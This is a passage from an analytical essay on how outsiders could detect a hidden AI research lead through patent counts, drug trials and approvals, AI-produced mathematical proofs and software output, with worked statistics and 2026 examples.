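Year four is unusually high, but the saving of 1.5 is less than the charge of 2.1, so the method treats it as chance. Year six has the same number of patents, so at the end of that year the result is the same. After year seven, the combined saving for years six and seven is 4.4, which exceeds the charge, so the method reports a burst that began in year six. An outsider would therefore learn about the burst a year late, on top of the 18 months or more that the patents took to appear.

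The result depends heavily on the normal rate. Kleinberg estimated it from the whole series, which here gives an average of 27 because the burst raises it. At that rate, only year eight favours a burst, by 1.4, but the method finds none. Outsiders looking for a new AI research lead should therefore take the normal rate from years before the suspected lead began.

Using a laboratory's share of all patents, as in Kleinberg's version for batches, helps exclude causes that affect everyone, such as a new law. It wouldn't exclude SoftBank, whose share of new generative AI patent families rose from almost nothing to about 8%.

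### Correcting for quality

Economists have several ways to give less weight to trivial patents. The simplest is to count only patent families with filings in more than one country, since applicants are unlikely to pay for foreign patents on an invention they consider worthless. Between 2023 and 2025, the total number of generative AI families grew by 169%, but the number of international ones grew by only 71%, from 1,931 to 3,297. WIPO warns that some recent families will still become international, so the true difference is probably smaller.

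This correction can also undercount a leader. All eleven OpenAI patents and applications that IPKat found in 2024 were American. OpenAI was also seeking protection abroad, but those applications weren't public yet, so it would have scored zero in a count of international families nearly two years after ChatGPT came out.

Another approach is to weight each patent by how often later patents cite it. *A Penny for Your Quotes* (Trajtenberg, 1990) tested this on CT scanners. Simple patent counts mainly tracked how much companies spent on research, while citation-weighted counts tracked how much the improvements were worth to patients and hospitals.

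Citations to scientific papers show how much difference such weighting can make. WIPO's *Patent Landscape Report* (2024) ranked OpenAI 325th among institutions by its number of papers on generative AI, but 13th by citations. Its 48 papers had been cited 11,816 times, or nearly 250 times each. China and the United States published similar numbers of papers, but American papers were cited far more. Weighting would have helped outsiders recognise OpenAI, but only because it had published its early work.

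Renewals are a third measure, but they are of little use for a young technology. The owner of a US patent has to pay fees three and a half, seven and a half and eleven and a half years after the grant to keep it in force, so worthless patents tend to lapse. WIPO found that 89% of the generative AI patent families published between 2014 and 2023 were still active at the end of 2023. More than a quarter had been published that same year, so their owners had had little time to abandon them.

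The table shows when each measure would be available for an invention whose owner first applies for an American patent in January 2027 and receives it in January 2029. The citation period is five years, a common choice.

| Measure | Available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simple count | July 2028 | Includes trivial patents |
| Filings in several countries | July 2028 to early 2030 | Misses inventors who file only at home |
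| Citations over five years | July 2033 | Favours inventions in crowded fields |
| First renewal | January 2033 | Shows only that the owner thinks the patent is worth a fee |

The range for foreign filings is wide because applicants who use the international system have 30 months from their first filing to choose countries. Citation and renewal data become available four and a half to five years later than a simple count. Either would probably show whether SoftBank's patents are mostly worthless, but not until about 2030.

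## Drug approvals and clinical trials

A surge of drug approvals would be much better evidence of real inventions than a surge of patents, though it would arrive much later. A drug has to work in people before a regulator approves it, whereas SoftBank could turn its employees' suggestions into thousands of patent applications within months.

### From a target to an approved drug

Drug research usually starts with a target, typically a protein involved in a disease. Chemists look for molecules that act on it and test the most promising ones in cells and animals. Human trials follow in three phases. Phase 1 consists of small safety tests, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing drug in hundreds or thousands of patients. The company then applies for approval. The FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026), an annual report on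 new drugs, gives 10–12 months as the usual length of a review.

IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) reports that developing a drug takes ten to fifteen years, including about ten years of clinical development, and that roughly 90% of drugs that enter human trials fail. It gives historical success rates of 40–65% for phase 1 and about 40% for phase 2. These figures are only rough guides, because IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that advises drug companies on AI, collects them from other people's papers and press releases.

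Of 100 drugs that start trials, around 50 get through phase 1 and 20 through phase 2. Ten would reach patients if half of those 20 got through both phase 3 and the regulator's review. Many drugs that fail a review get another chance. Of the 46 novel drugs the FDA approved in 2025, seven needed more than one attempt.

AI can speed up early research, but so far it has had little effect on clinical trials. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) describes DSP-1181, a drug that the British company Exscientia designed with AI. The exploratory research took less than a year, compared with an industry average of about four and a half years. The drug entered trials in January 2020, and its developers dropped it in 2022.

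### When a tripling of good candidates would show

Suppose a company normally starts human trials of four new drugs a year. From January 2027, its AI triples the number of molecules ready for animal tests without changing each one's chance of success. The table uses round numbers, for illustration, for how long each stage takes. It assumes that a typical drug spends 18 months in animal tests, two years in phase 1, three and a half years in each later phase and a year in review. A fast one spends a year in animal tests, a year in phase 1, 18 months in each later phase and two months in review.

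| Event | Typical drug | Fast drug | Number a year before | Number a year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human trials start | Mid-2028 | Early 2028 | 4 | 12 |
| Phase 2 starts | Mid-2030 | Early 2029 | 2 | 6 |
| Phase 2 succeeds | Early 2034 | Mid-2030 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| FDA approves the drug | Mid-2038 | Early 2032 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

A company that started an average of four trials a year, at random times, would start twelve or more in only about one year out of 1,100. An outsider who could see every trial would therefore notice the change by 2029.

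Drug approvals are too rare to reveal an AI research lead quickly. A company that gets one approval every two and a half years would average 3.6 in three years if AI tripled its rate, but even at the old rate it would get four or more in three years about 3% of the time. If the AI started work in 2027, an outsider who relied on approvals of typical drugs could hardly be confident of the increase before 2041, 14 years later. National totals are even less sensitive, because normal variation would hide a few extra drugs from one company.

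Approvals do have the advantage of reflecting quality. If the AI also chose better targets and doubled the success rate in phase 2, approvals would eventually rise sixfold, while first trials would still only triple.

### Whether 2026 was a burst

The FDA's annual report gives these totals for novel drug approvals:

| 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
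| 22 | 46 | 59 | 48 | 53 | 50 | 37 | 54 | 50 | 46 |

The figure for 2023 is one lower than BioCentury's, possibly because the agency occasionally reclassifies a drug after approving it.

By 9 October 2026 the FDA had listed as many novel drugs as in the whole of 2025. The financial news agency RTTNews has since reported six more approvals that appear to qualify. Its *Biotech Stocks Facing FDA Decision In November 2026* (2026) mentions Hibsago, for hepatitis B, and its *Biotech Stocks Facing FDA Decision In December 2026* (2026) mentions Sunharbo, Lembaz, Infilbray, Wilserdly and Welgemda. These would bring the 2026 total to at least 52 by 23 November. RTTNews' *Biotech Stocks Facing FDA Decision In December 2025* (2025) gives 39 approvals for January to November 2025 and 43 for the same months of 2024.

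2026 has been a good year for new drugs, but not a burst. At 50 approvals a year, we would expect 50 × 282/365, or about 38.6, by 9 October. If approvals arrive independently, the chance of 46 or more by then is about 14%. For the later count, we would expect 44.8 by 23 November, and the chance of 52 or more is about 16%.

The result depends on the baseline. The chance of 46 or more approvals by 9 October falls to 6% with the ten-year average of 46.5 a year, and to 0.3% with the FDA's average of 38 a year since 2007. An analyst who used the average since 2007 would therefore report a burst in 2026, although most of the rise had happened by 2018.

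Yearly totals also vary more than the model of independent approvals predicts, with a standard deviation over the ten years of 10.4 rather than 6.8. Allowing for the extra variation raises the 14% to about 23%. Nearly all of the extra variation comes from 2016, when the total was only 22. Under the model, a total that low should occur less than once in 10,000 years, but the other nine years fit the model well.

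Approvals are also uneven within a year. According to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Mid-Year Review* (2025), the FDA had approved 28 drugs by the middle of 2021, 56% of that year's total, and 16 by the middle of 2022, 43% of that year's total. In 2026 it approved 23 drugs in the first six months and another 23 by 9 October. Extrapolating from the July to 9 October period alone would give a forecast of 83 approvals a year.

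Even a real rise in approvals in 2026 would be weak evidence about today's AI, because most of these drugs must have entered trials years before current systems existed. Any effect would appear sooner in applications to start testing a drug in people. The FDA received over 3,000 of these in 2025, a number it calls comparable with recent years. AI has therefore not caused a general surge at that stage either, but eight extra applications from one company would not be noticeable in a total of 3,000.

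### How faster reviews can create a burst

A regulator can cause a burst of approvals by speeding up its reviews, without any increase in inventions. Suppose it receives 50 successful applications a year, spread evenly, and normally takes 12 months to review each one. At the start of year two it cuts the review to two months for new applications, and at the start of year four it goes back to 12.

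| Year | Review time for new applications | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 50 |
| 2 | 2 months | 92 |
| 3 | 2 months | 50 |
| 4 | 12 months | 8 |
| 5 | 12 months | 50 |

In year two the regulator approves everything left in the previous year's queue and most of the new applications. The resulting rise in approvals is artificial, as is the fall in year four.

The FDA has tried faster reviews on a small scale. In June 2025 it announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which aims to cut reviews to one or two months for companies that serve federal priorities, such as lower drug prices or manufacturing in the United States. BioSpace (2026) reported that Partner Therapeutics applied in April 2026 to sell its drug Bizengri for a rare bile duct cancer and received approval in May, two days after the voucher became public. The FDA (2026) based the decision on a trial of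 19 patients, of whom 36.8% responded.

Bizengri isn't on the FDA's list of novel drugs for 2026 because it was already on sale for other cancers. The programme's first approval wouldn't count as novel either, because it brought back an old antibiotic. But the weight-loss pill Foundayo, the cholesterol drug Lipfendra and the pancreatic cancer drug Rasonque all had vouchers and are on the list. If none of the three would have been approved by 9 October without a voucher, the count would have been 43. A count at least that high would occur by chance about 26% of the time.

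The vouchers may soon stop affecting approval totals. BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton* (2026) cites a Reuters report that 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers had won approval by November, and that the FDA had awarded no new vouchers since May. Anonymous sources told Reuters that the FDA had shelved the programme, but the agency says work on it continues. If the programme ends, some approvals will come later than they would have with vouchers, and an outsider could mistake the delay for a slowdown in research.

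### Three drugs and the label "AI-discovered"

The FDA's approval records and ClinicalTrials.gov don't indicate whether AI helped to discover a drug. Any list of "AI drugs" therefore depends on how the people who compiled it define the term.

Rentosertib is the strongest example of an AI-discovered drug. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine of Hong Kong, says that one of its AI systems identified the target, a protein called TNIK, and another generated the molecule.

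IntuitionLabs reports that 71 patients in China took part in the phase 2a trial, a small, early stage of phase 2 testing. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 mL more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20.3 mL less. The difference is encouraging, but the patients were split among several dose groups, so each group was small, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years.

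The first patient in Insilico's phase 3 trial received a dose on 9 September 2026. The company plans to treat 320 patients, each for a year, at 47 centres in China. If recruitment takes a year, the last patient will finish treatment in September 2028, and approval before 2029 is unlikely. China's regulator may well approve the drug before the FDA does, in which case outsiders who track only FDA approvals would miss the first approval.

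Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is closer to approval. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data on $4B psoriasis bet* (2026) reports that in two phase 3 trials, 61.3% and 51.9% of patients on zasocitinib had improved by at least 90% on a standard severity score after 16 weeks. The figures were 16.8% and 15.9% for apremilast, an existing pill, and 5% and 4% for placebo. IntuitionLabs reports that the FDA accepted Takeda's application in September 2026 and expects to decide in the first quarter of 2027.

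Some news outlets have called zasocitinib an AI-designed pill, but AI didn't find the protein it targets. Bristol Myers Squibb had a drug against the same protein on the market by 2022. Nimbus Therapeutics and the software company Schrödinger began work on zasocitinib around 2016. They used free energy perturbation, which calculates from the laws of physics how much a small change to a molecule strengthens or weakens its binding to a protein. Whether that counts as AI depends on how broadly the term is defined. Even with this help, the drug will have taken about eleven years to reach the FDA's decision.

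The FDA (2026) approved lirafugratinib, a drug for a genetically defined type of bile duct cancer, on 23 September, after a trial in 116 patients without a comparison group. Elevar Therapeutics (2026), which will sell the drug, reports that 46% of patients responded. In its announcement, Elevar explains how the drug works and says it licensed the drug from Relay Therapeutics, but does not say how Relay discovered it.

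Relay used its Dynamo platform, which designs drugs around the way proteins move, for another cancer drug, RLY-2608. Lirafugratinib probably has a similar origin. IntuitionLabs includes Relay in its survey of "AI-native" companies with drugs in trials, yet in October, three weeks after lirafugratinib's approval, the consultancy still said the FDA had never approved an AI-discovered drug. Both statements are defensible if IntuitionLabs defines an AI company more loosely than an AI drug.

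| What counts as an AI drug | First FDA approval |
|---|---|
| AI chose the target and generated the molecule | None yet, with rentosertib in phase 3 |
| Any drug from a company that calls itself AI-based | Lirafugratinib in September 2026, or earlier |
| Any drug that chemists designed with substantial help from computers | Probably decades ago |

A company seeking investors will favour a loose definition of "AI drug", and one trying to hide its lead can avoid the label. A sudden increase in news reports of "AI drugs" could therefore reflect a change in marketing.

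### How AI-derived drugs have done in trials

The most careful recent count that IntuitionLabs cites, an analysis for the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, found 117 drugs from 63 companies that had entered human trials and been developed with some use of AI. Sixty had completed phase 1, and only eight phase 2. Another tracker, which uses its own definition, lists more than 173 programmes, up from about two dozen in late 2023. Growth that fast is probably due in part to relabelling.

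Many of the drugs are too new to have completed phase 2 trials, so the small number of completed trials doesn't mean that the rest failed. A completed trial may also have been unsuccessful.

IntuitionLabs takes its success rates from a 2024 analysis in *Drug Discovery Today*. AI-discovered molecules succeeded in 80–90% of phase 1 trials, compared with the historical 40–65%, but in only about 40% of phase 2 trials, which is no better than usual. If the phase 1 rate were 85% and nothing else changed, 100 drugs would lead to 17 approvals instead of ten. That would be a large improvement for the industry, but the estimate is based on few drugs. The companies may also have picked familiar targets, which make safe molecules easier to find with or without AI.

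The ordinary phase 2 results matter more, because a wrong choice of target usually shows up in phase 2. The chemist Derek Lowe argues that AI is still poor at choosing targets and predicting toxicity in humans. The phase 2 figures fit his point about targets, while the high success rate in phase 1 counts somewhat against his point about toxicity. AI doesn't prevent serious harm, though. Schrödinger stopped developing one cancer drug in August 2025 after the treatment killed two patients in phase 1.

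A much higher phase 2 success rate could show an AI research lead sooner than approvals would. If the normal rate is 40%, a company would have at least eight successes in ten drugs by luck only about 1.2% of the time. The company in the earlier example would have ten phase 2 results within about two years of its first results, which means by late 2035 for typical drugs and early 2032 for fast ones.

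An outsider would need to allow for how many companies they are watching. If each of the 63 companies in the 2026 count had ten results, there would be a more than 50% chance that at least one had eight successes by luck.

### What a company can hide once trials begin

For typical drugs in the example, phase 2 trials start eight years before approval, so trial registrations give much earlier warning of a research lead than approvals do. Phase 1 trials start two years before phase 2, but companies don't have to register them in the United States. A company could fake a surge in registrations by testing weak drugs, but trials cost far more than patent applications.

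Many AI drug companies announce their progress before it would appear in a trial registry, because they need investors and partners. By April 2026, Insilico had publicly reported selecting 30 molecules for development and receiving permission to test 13 in people. A leader with enough money of its own could keep its progress secret until it had to register a trial.

Isomorphic Labs shows why a lack of registered trials is hard to interpret. Alphabet set up the company to develop medicines using AlphaFold, and it raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. By mid-2026 it hadn't disclosed any drugs in human trials, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had moved the target date for the first trials from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026. A ranking by registered trials would put it below dozens of much smaller companies. It could be well ahead in research and still preparing its first trials, or it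 could be struggling to turn good predictions into drugs.

Once trials begin, a company can't easily hide that it has a new drug. Doctors and patients at dozens of hospitals know about it, and some of them will see whether it works. The company can still conceal several things:

- It can keep quiet about AI's role in finding the molecule.
- It can license its drugs to others. Elevar's name is on the approval of Relay's drug, and Takeda's is on the application for zasocitinib. If a leader licensed 30 drugs to 30 companies, each would seem to have had one success.
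- It can slow a drug down and blame ordinary commercial reasons, as Gilead allegedly did with a better HIV medicine.

Licensing deals often appear in financial news. In March 2026, for instance, Eli Lilly agreed to pay Insilico up to $2.75 billion, including $115 million upfront. Outsiders who traced each new drug to its original inventor could discover that many came from the same laboratory, but private companies don't have to announce such deals.

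The largest hidden group would probably be drugs that never enter a trial. IntuitionLabs cites an estimate that clinical development costs about $1.4 billion for each approved drug. If an AI designed a thousand promising molecules a year, its owner would soon exhaust the testing budget. The owner would test a few and keep the rest in its files, even if it didn't want to be secretive.

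## Scientific results and software releases

Mathematicians can post a proof online the day they finish it, so an AI research lead that extends to mathematics could show there long before it shows in medicine. One case to examine is the hundreds of proofs that OpenAI published in autumn 2026 from a model that nobody outside the company could use.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, nobody could say whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with some quantity growing without limit in a finite time. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had proved that such a breakdown can happen.

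The system took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to write and verify a formal version, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The recording delay could therefore have been less than five days. The formal version is in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

Mathematicians believed the proof but learned little from it. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says the 166-page paper "is not written for humans" but thinks it could help the field after a serious rewrite.

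A dispute over credit followed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the same problem. They had already published Lean proofs while OpenAI was still briefing reporters by phone, according to Stan's *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (2026). Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that the two accused OpenAI of accessing their data, using their ideas and then spending about $15 million on computing power to finish first. OpenAI denies the allegations.

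The proof is weaker evidence of a lead than the prize suggests, because mathematicians had expected this Millennium problem to be the next one solved. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI also says it tried these problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. That fits Mosel's model, in which an innovator has more reason to disclose a discovery when a rival probably has it too.

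### 722 manuscripts in one day

Later in September OpenAI said that its internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. It didn't say which ones or when it would publish them, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. On 6 October the company put 722 manuscripts in a public online repository.

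The 722 manuscripts belong to 372 families. A family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, so 372 is the better count of discoveries. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that the manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, because the company's existing mathematics tests had become too easy for it.

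Most results came from one fixed procedure and took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Nearly all came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt, whereas the Navier–Stokes proof had needed a large group of agents, according to *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* in The Indian Express.

Two of the results give an idea of the level:

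- The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are distributed. It implies that the function has no zeros whose real part is greater than 1/2. The model claims to have proved this for real parts greater than 7/8. Previously mathematicians could exclude only a region that becomes thinner and thinner further up the complex plane.
- Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n³ steps. Mathematicians had reduced the exponent to roughly 2.37, and the model claims 2.25. thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, quotes a summary that calls the result impractical so far, so even a famous advance like this one might never appear in a product.

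### What a computer has checked and what it hasn't

Sources differ on how much of the release has a Lean proof. Two days after publication, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported Lean proofs for 127 of the solved problems, or 34%. A few days later, Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reported 300 formalised results, and at the end of November Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave 42% of the main results. Since 300 is 42% of the 722 manuscripts, the higher figures may count manuscripts rather than problems. Either way, more than half of the main results had no formal proof in late November.

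A result can be sound without a Lean proof. In May 2026 OpenAI published an AI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the written proof was 18 pages long, while the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the paper could simply cite. A Lean proof establishes the formal statement, but a mathematician still has to confirm that this statement matches the original problem and that the answer is new and worth having.

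OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a sign error had invalidated the central argument of one, and the other two depended on it. The company revised another 14 to repair proofs, clarify assumptions or correct a citation. None of the withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof.

Mathematicians have been divided since then. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he also expects the proofs without Lean versions to contain errors, some possibly serious. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Michael Douglas of Harvard thinks the release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. The Association for Human Mathematics asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

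Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts close to his speciality, number theory. He considered only seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. If that proportion of relevant manuscripts held for the whole release, which is a big assumption, about 170 would be relevant. That would still be a burst, so the doubts about quality are more about how large it was than whether it happened.

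### What outsiders learned about a model they couldn't use

The release showed outsiders that the hidden model could, at a minimum, solve some problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, and do so fairly cheaply. If each family answers one of the 4,000 problems, the model produced a publishable result for roughly 9% of them.

OpenAI didn't disclose which problems the model had failed on, the model's name, the prompts or the computing time for each problem, and it published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten families. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating the claims about a single agent and a single prompt as unverified until other people can use the model. People can check a proof without the model, but they need access to it to check claims about how easily it found the proof.

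OpenAI also chose when to publish, and nothing required it to publish in October, or at all. Its model kept producing proofs in private throughout September, while outsiders saw one paper and a vague claim. Information Age suggests that the company may have wanted to move the discussion on from Navier–Stokes, or to impress investors before a planned stock market listing. These are guesses, but either motive would make the date of a burst depend on publicity as much as on research.

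OpenAI took advice on how to release the results from a group of nine mathematicians set up after the Navier–Stokes dispute, but the group has no say over how fast the company pursues new results internally. According to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, the group also said in September that it did not approve of laboratories testing closed models on hard mathematical problems. If laboratories stopped these tests, outsiders would lose one of the few early signs of a hidden model's ability.

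The record for 2026 looks like rapid acceleration, with one major OpenAI result in May, ten in August and 372 families in October, though some of this may reflect how many problems the company tried. The August results came from GPT-6 Astra before its release. *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* (Harvey, 2026) reports that, according to Alpöge, a public version of Anthropic's Claude reproduced about half of them within 24 hours. Reproducing a result is easier once someone has announced it, but thezvi quotes a user who says that agents running on public models had already solved some of the October problems.

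The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* argues that a discovery shows a gain in capability only if earlier models fail at the same problem. Otherwise, an earlier model might have made the discovery months sooner if someone had paid to run it on the problem.

Rivals' shorter publication records are also hard to interpret. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google have reported mathematical advances too. OpenAI has published far more, but a rival could have a similar collection of proofs that it hasn't released.

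### The same problems on the same budget

A fair comparison needs the same problems, the same budget and a record of failures. Epoch AI tried to provide all three in September 2026 with FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 open problems that Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked them from 652 unsolved ones for their interest and difficulty (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). A solution to any of them, if found by a human, would have deserved a paper in a high-level journal.

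Each model got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It had no internet access but could consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. To score, it had to write a proof or disproof in Lean that passed an independent checker.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Two successes would normally be weak evidence that Astra is better, because if Astra and one equally good model solved two problems between them by luck, Astra would get both about a quarter of the time. But when Epoch AI ran Astra on those two problems again, it succeeded in all ten attempts, so an equally good model should have solved them too.

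The further attempts brought the number of problems Astra had solved at least once to five, but they don't count toward its score because they used larger budgets and different set-ups.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
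| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The successes look cheap because the table leaves out the cost of failed attempts. In the benchmark run, Astra's two solutions cost $465 together, but the whole run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per problem solved. All attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. The three additional solutions therefore cost about $200,000 more, or nearly $67,000 each.

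### Why discoveries per dollar are a better measure

The number of discoveries a laboratory publishes rises with its spending as well as with the ability of its AI. If two laboratories each publish 50 proofs, but one spent $500,000 and the other $10 million, the first laboratory's AI is 20 times as productive per dollar. A laboratory with weaker AI but more money could even publish more than the leader by trying more problems and making more attempts at each.

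The cost of a result has to include failed attempts. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find its ten August results cost roughly $2,000, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. That is roughly $200 per result, close to what Epoch AI paid for Astra's successful attempts in the benchmark. But Epoch AI's cost was more than 40 times higher once failed attempts were included. After the August results, Willison (2026) asked how many problems OpenAI had paid to attempt without success. For the October results, including failed attempts raises the time per result from three hours to about 32, if failed attempts took as long as successful ones.

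Two laboratories' figures are comparable only on similar problems, because AI solves the easy problems first, as the rising costs in Epoch AI's figures show. Epoch AI also uses the prices that companies charge customers, and a company can cut its prices without improving its AI. For a model that isn't on sale, outsiders must rely on the company's own figure for the cost.

Still, a fixed set of problems can provide some evidence about a hidden model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's October release. Astra had solved five using more than $220,000. Bloom chose the problems before the release, so OpenAI couldn't have picked the set to suit its model. These results are better evidence than the 722 manuscripts that the hidden model was ahead of the public one, although OpenAI's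 budget for these problems is unknown.

### How a false burst arises

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom, who runs the website that listed them as "open", replied that the label meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed. The search was useful but produced no new proofs.

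A company that follows its own announcements may not notice a mistake like this, because anyone can count ten claims on the day they appear, but checking whether they are new requires someone who knows the field. The correction comes later and often reaches fewer people, so the number of announcements will tend to exceed the number of discoveries.

The number of discoveries credited to GNoME, a Google DeepMind system for predicting new crystals, depends heavily on what counts as a discovery. Merchant and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, reported 2.2 million new structures, of which they identified about 380,000 as the most stable. These were mostly calculations, not materials that anyone had made, and a database of predictions can grow by millions of entries without anyone making a new material. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence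 Driving Materials Discovery?*, examined the list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were close variations on known compounds, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements. Their criticism concerns a 2023 system, so it can't be used to judge what today's AI can do in a materials laboratory.

Some of the evidence is unsound. In *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT, described a large American company that had given an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in random order. Those with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and product prototypes rose by 17%. Prominent economists praised the paper, which seemed to fill a gap in the research. In May 2025, about six months after it appeared, MIT said it had "no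 confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for its withdrawal. The paper's figures still circulate, but they are not usable evidence of how AI affects patents.

In other cases the discovery is real but who made it is disputed. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. The New York Times then reported that a research group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If the group's account is right, part of what looked like an AI's discovery was people's unpublished work. Buckmaster has raised a similar worry that mathematicians who use AI models may unknowingly supply ideas for a later proof. Neither case proves that a company used what its customers typed. But when thousands of scientists discuss unfinished research with an AI, outsiders cannot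 easily separate its ideas from theirs, and the company that owns the AI may not be able to either.

Even an honest announcement of a correct result can leave out the people who did most of the work. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes complaints that one of the August announcements omitted recent human progress on the same problem. A reader who relied on the announcement would have credited the AI with the whole solution, when it had completed only the last part.

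### More papers and weaker signals of quality

Paper counts can also rise because language models help people write. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) studied about two million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. They used the wording of abstracts to estimate when each scientist started using a language model, then compared that scientist's output with that of similar scientists who hadn't. Adopters posted about a third more papers in a repository for physics, mathematics and computer science, and over 50% more in repositories for biology and the social sciences. The gains were largest for researchers who probably didn't speak English as a first language.

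That pattern suggests that easier writing is a cause. A chemist who needs two months instead of four to write up an experiment can publish more often without making more discoveries. The study also found that more sophisticated prose was no longer a reliable sign of quality. It went with a better chance of journal publication in papers written without a model, but a worse chance in papers written with one. Editors who used to set aside clumsily written papers now have to read the polished ones more closely.

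*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the use of AI tools of every kind across 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. More productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools, so AI need not have caused the whole difference. Research that used AI also covered a slightly narrower range of topics, perhaps because AI works best where there is already plenty of data.

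The clearest burst of weak papers comes from health research. *Explosion of formulaic research articles* (Suchak and colleagues, 2025) examined studies that link a single factor to a single disease using an open American health survey. Such papers averaged about four a year from 2014 to 2021, but 190 appeared in the first ten months of 2024. Many ignored well-known statistical precautions, and the researchers suspected that AI tools and companies that sell ready-made papers had contributed. Kleinberg's method would detect this burst with high confidence, even though it has nothing to do with a research lead.

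A more direct test of whether AI can do research is to give it a research question and have experts judge the answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol led to much the same outcome.

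Two cases are a small sample, and laboratories have released stronger models since July. The study still points to a difference from mathematics, where Lean can check a formal proof immediately, so a model can keep trying until it succeeds. No program can check whether an experiment answers the question it was meant to answer, and in this study people had to judge that.

### Where the gain goes between code and product

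Software should reveal an AI research lead sooner than other products, since a company can release a program as soon as it works. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases by only 30%. Downloads showed no matching rise.

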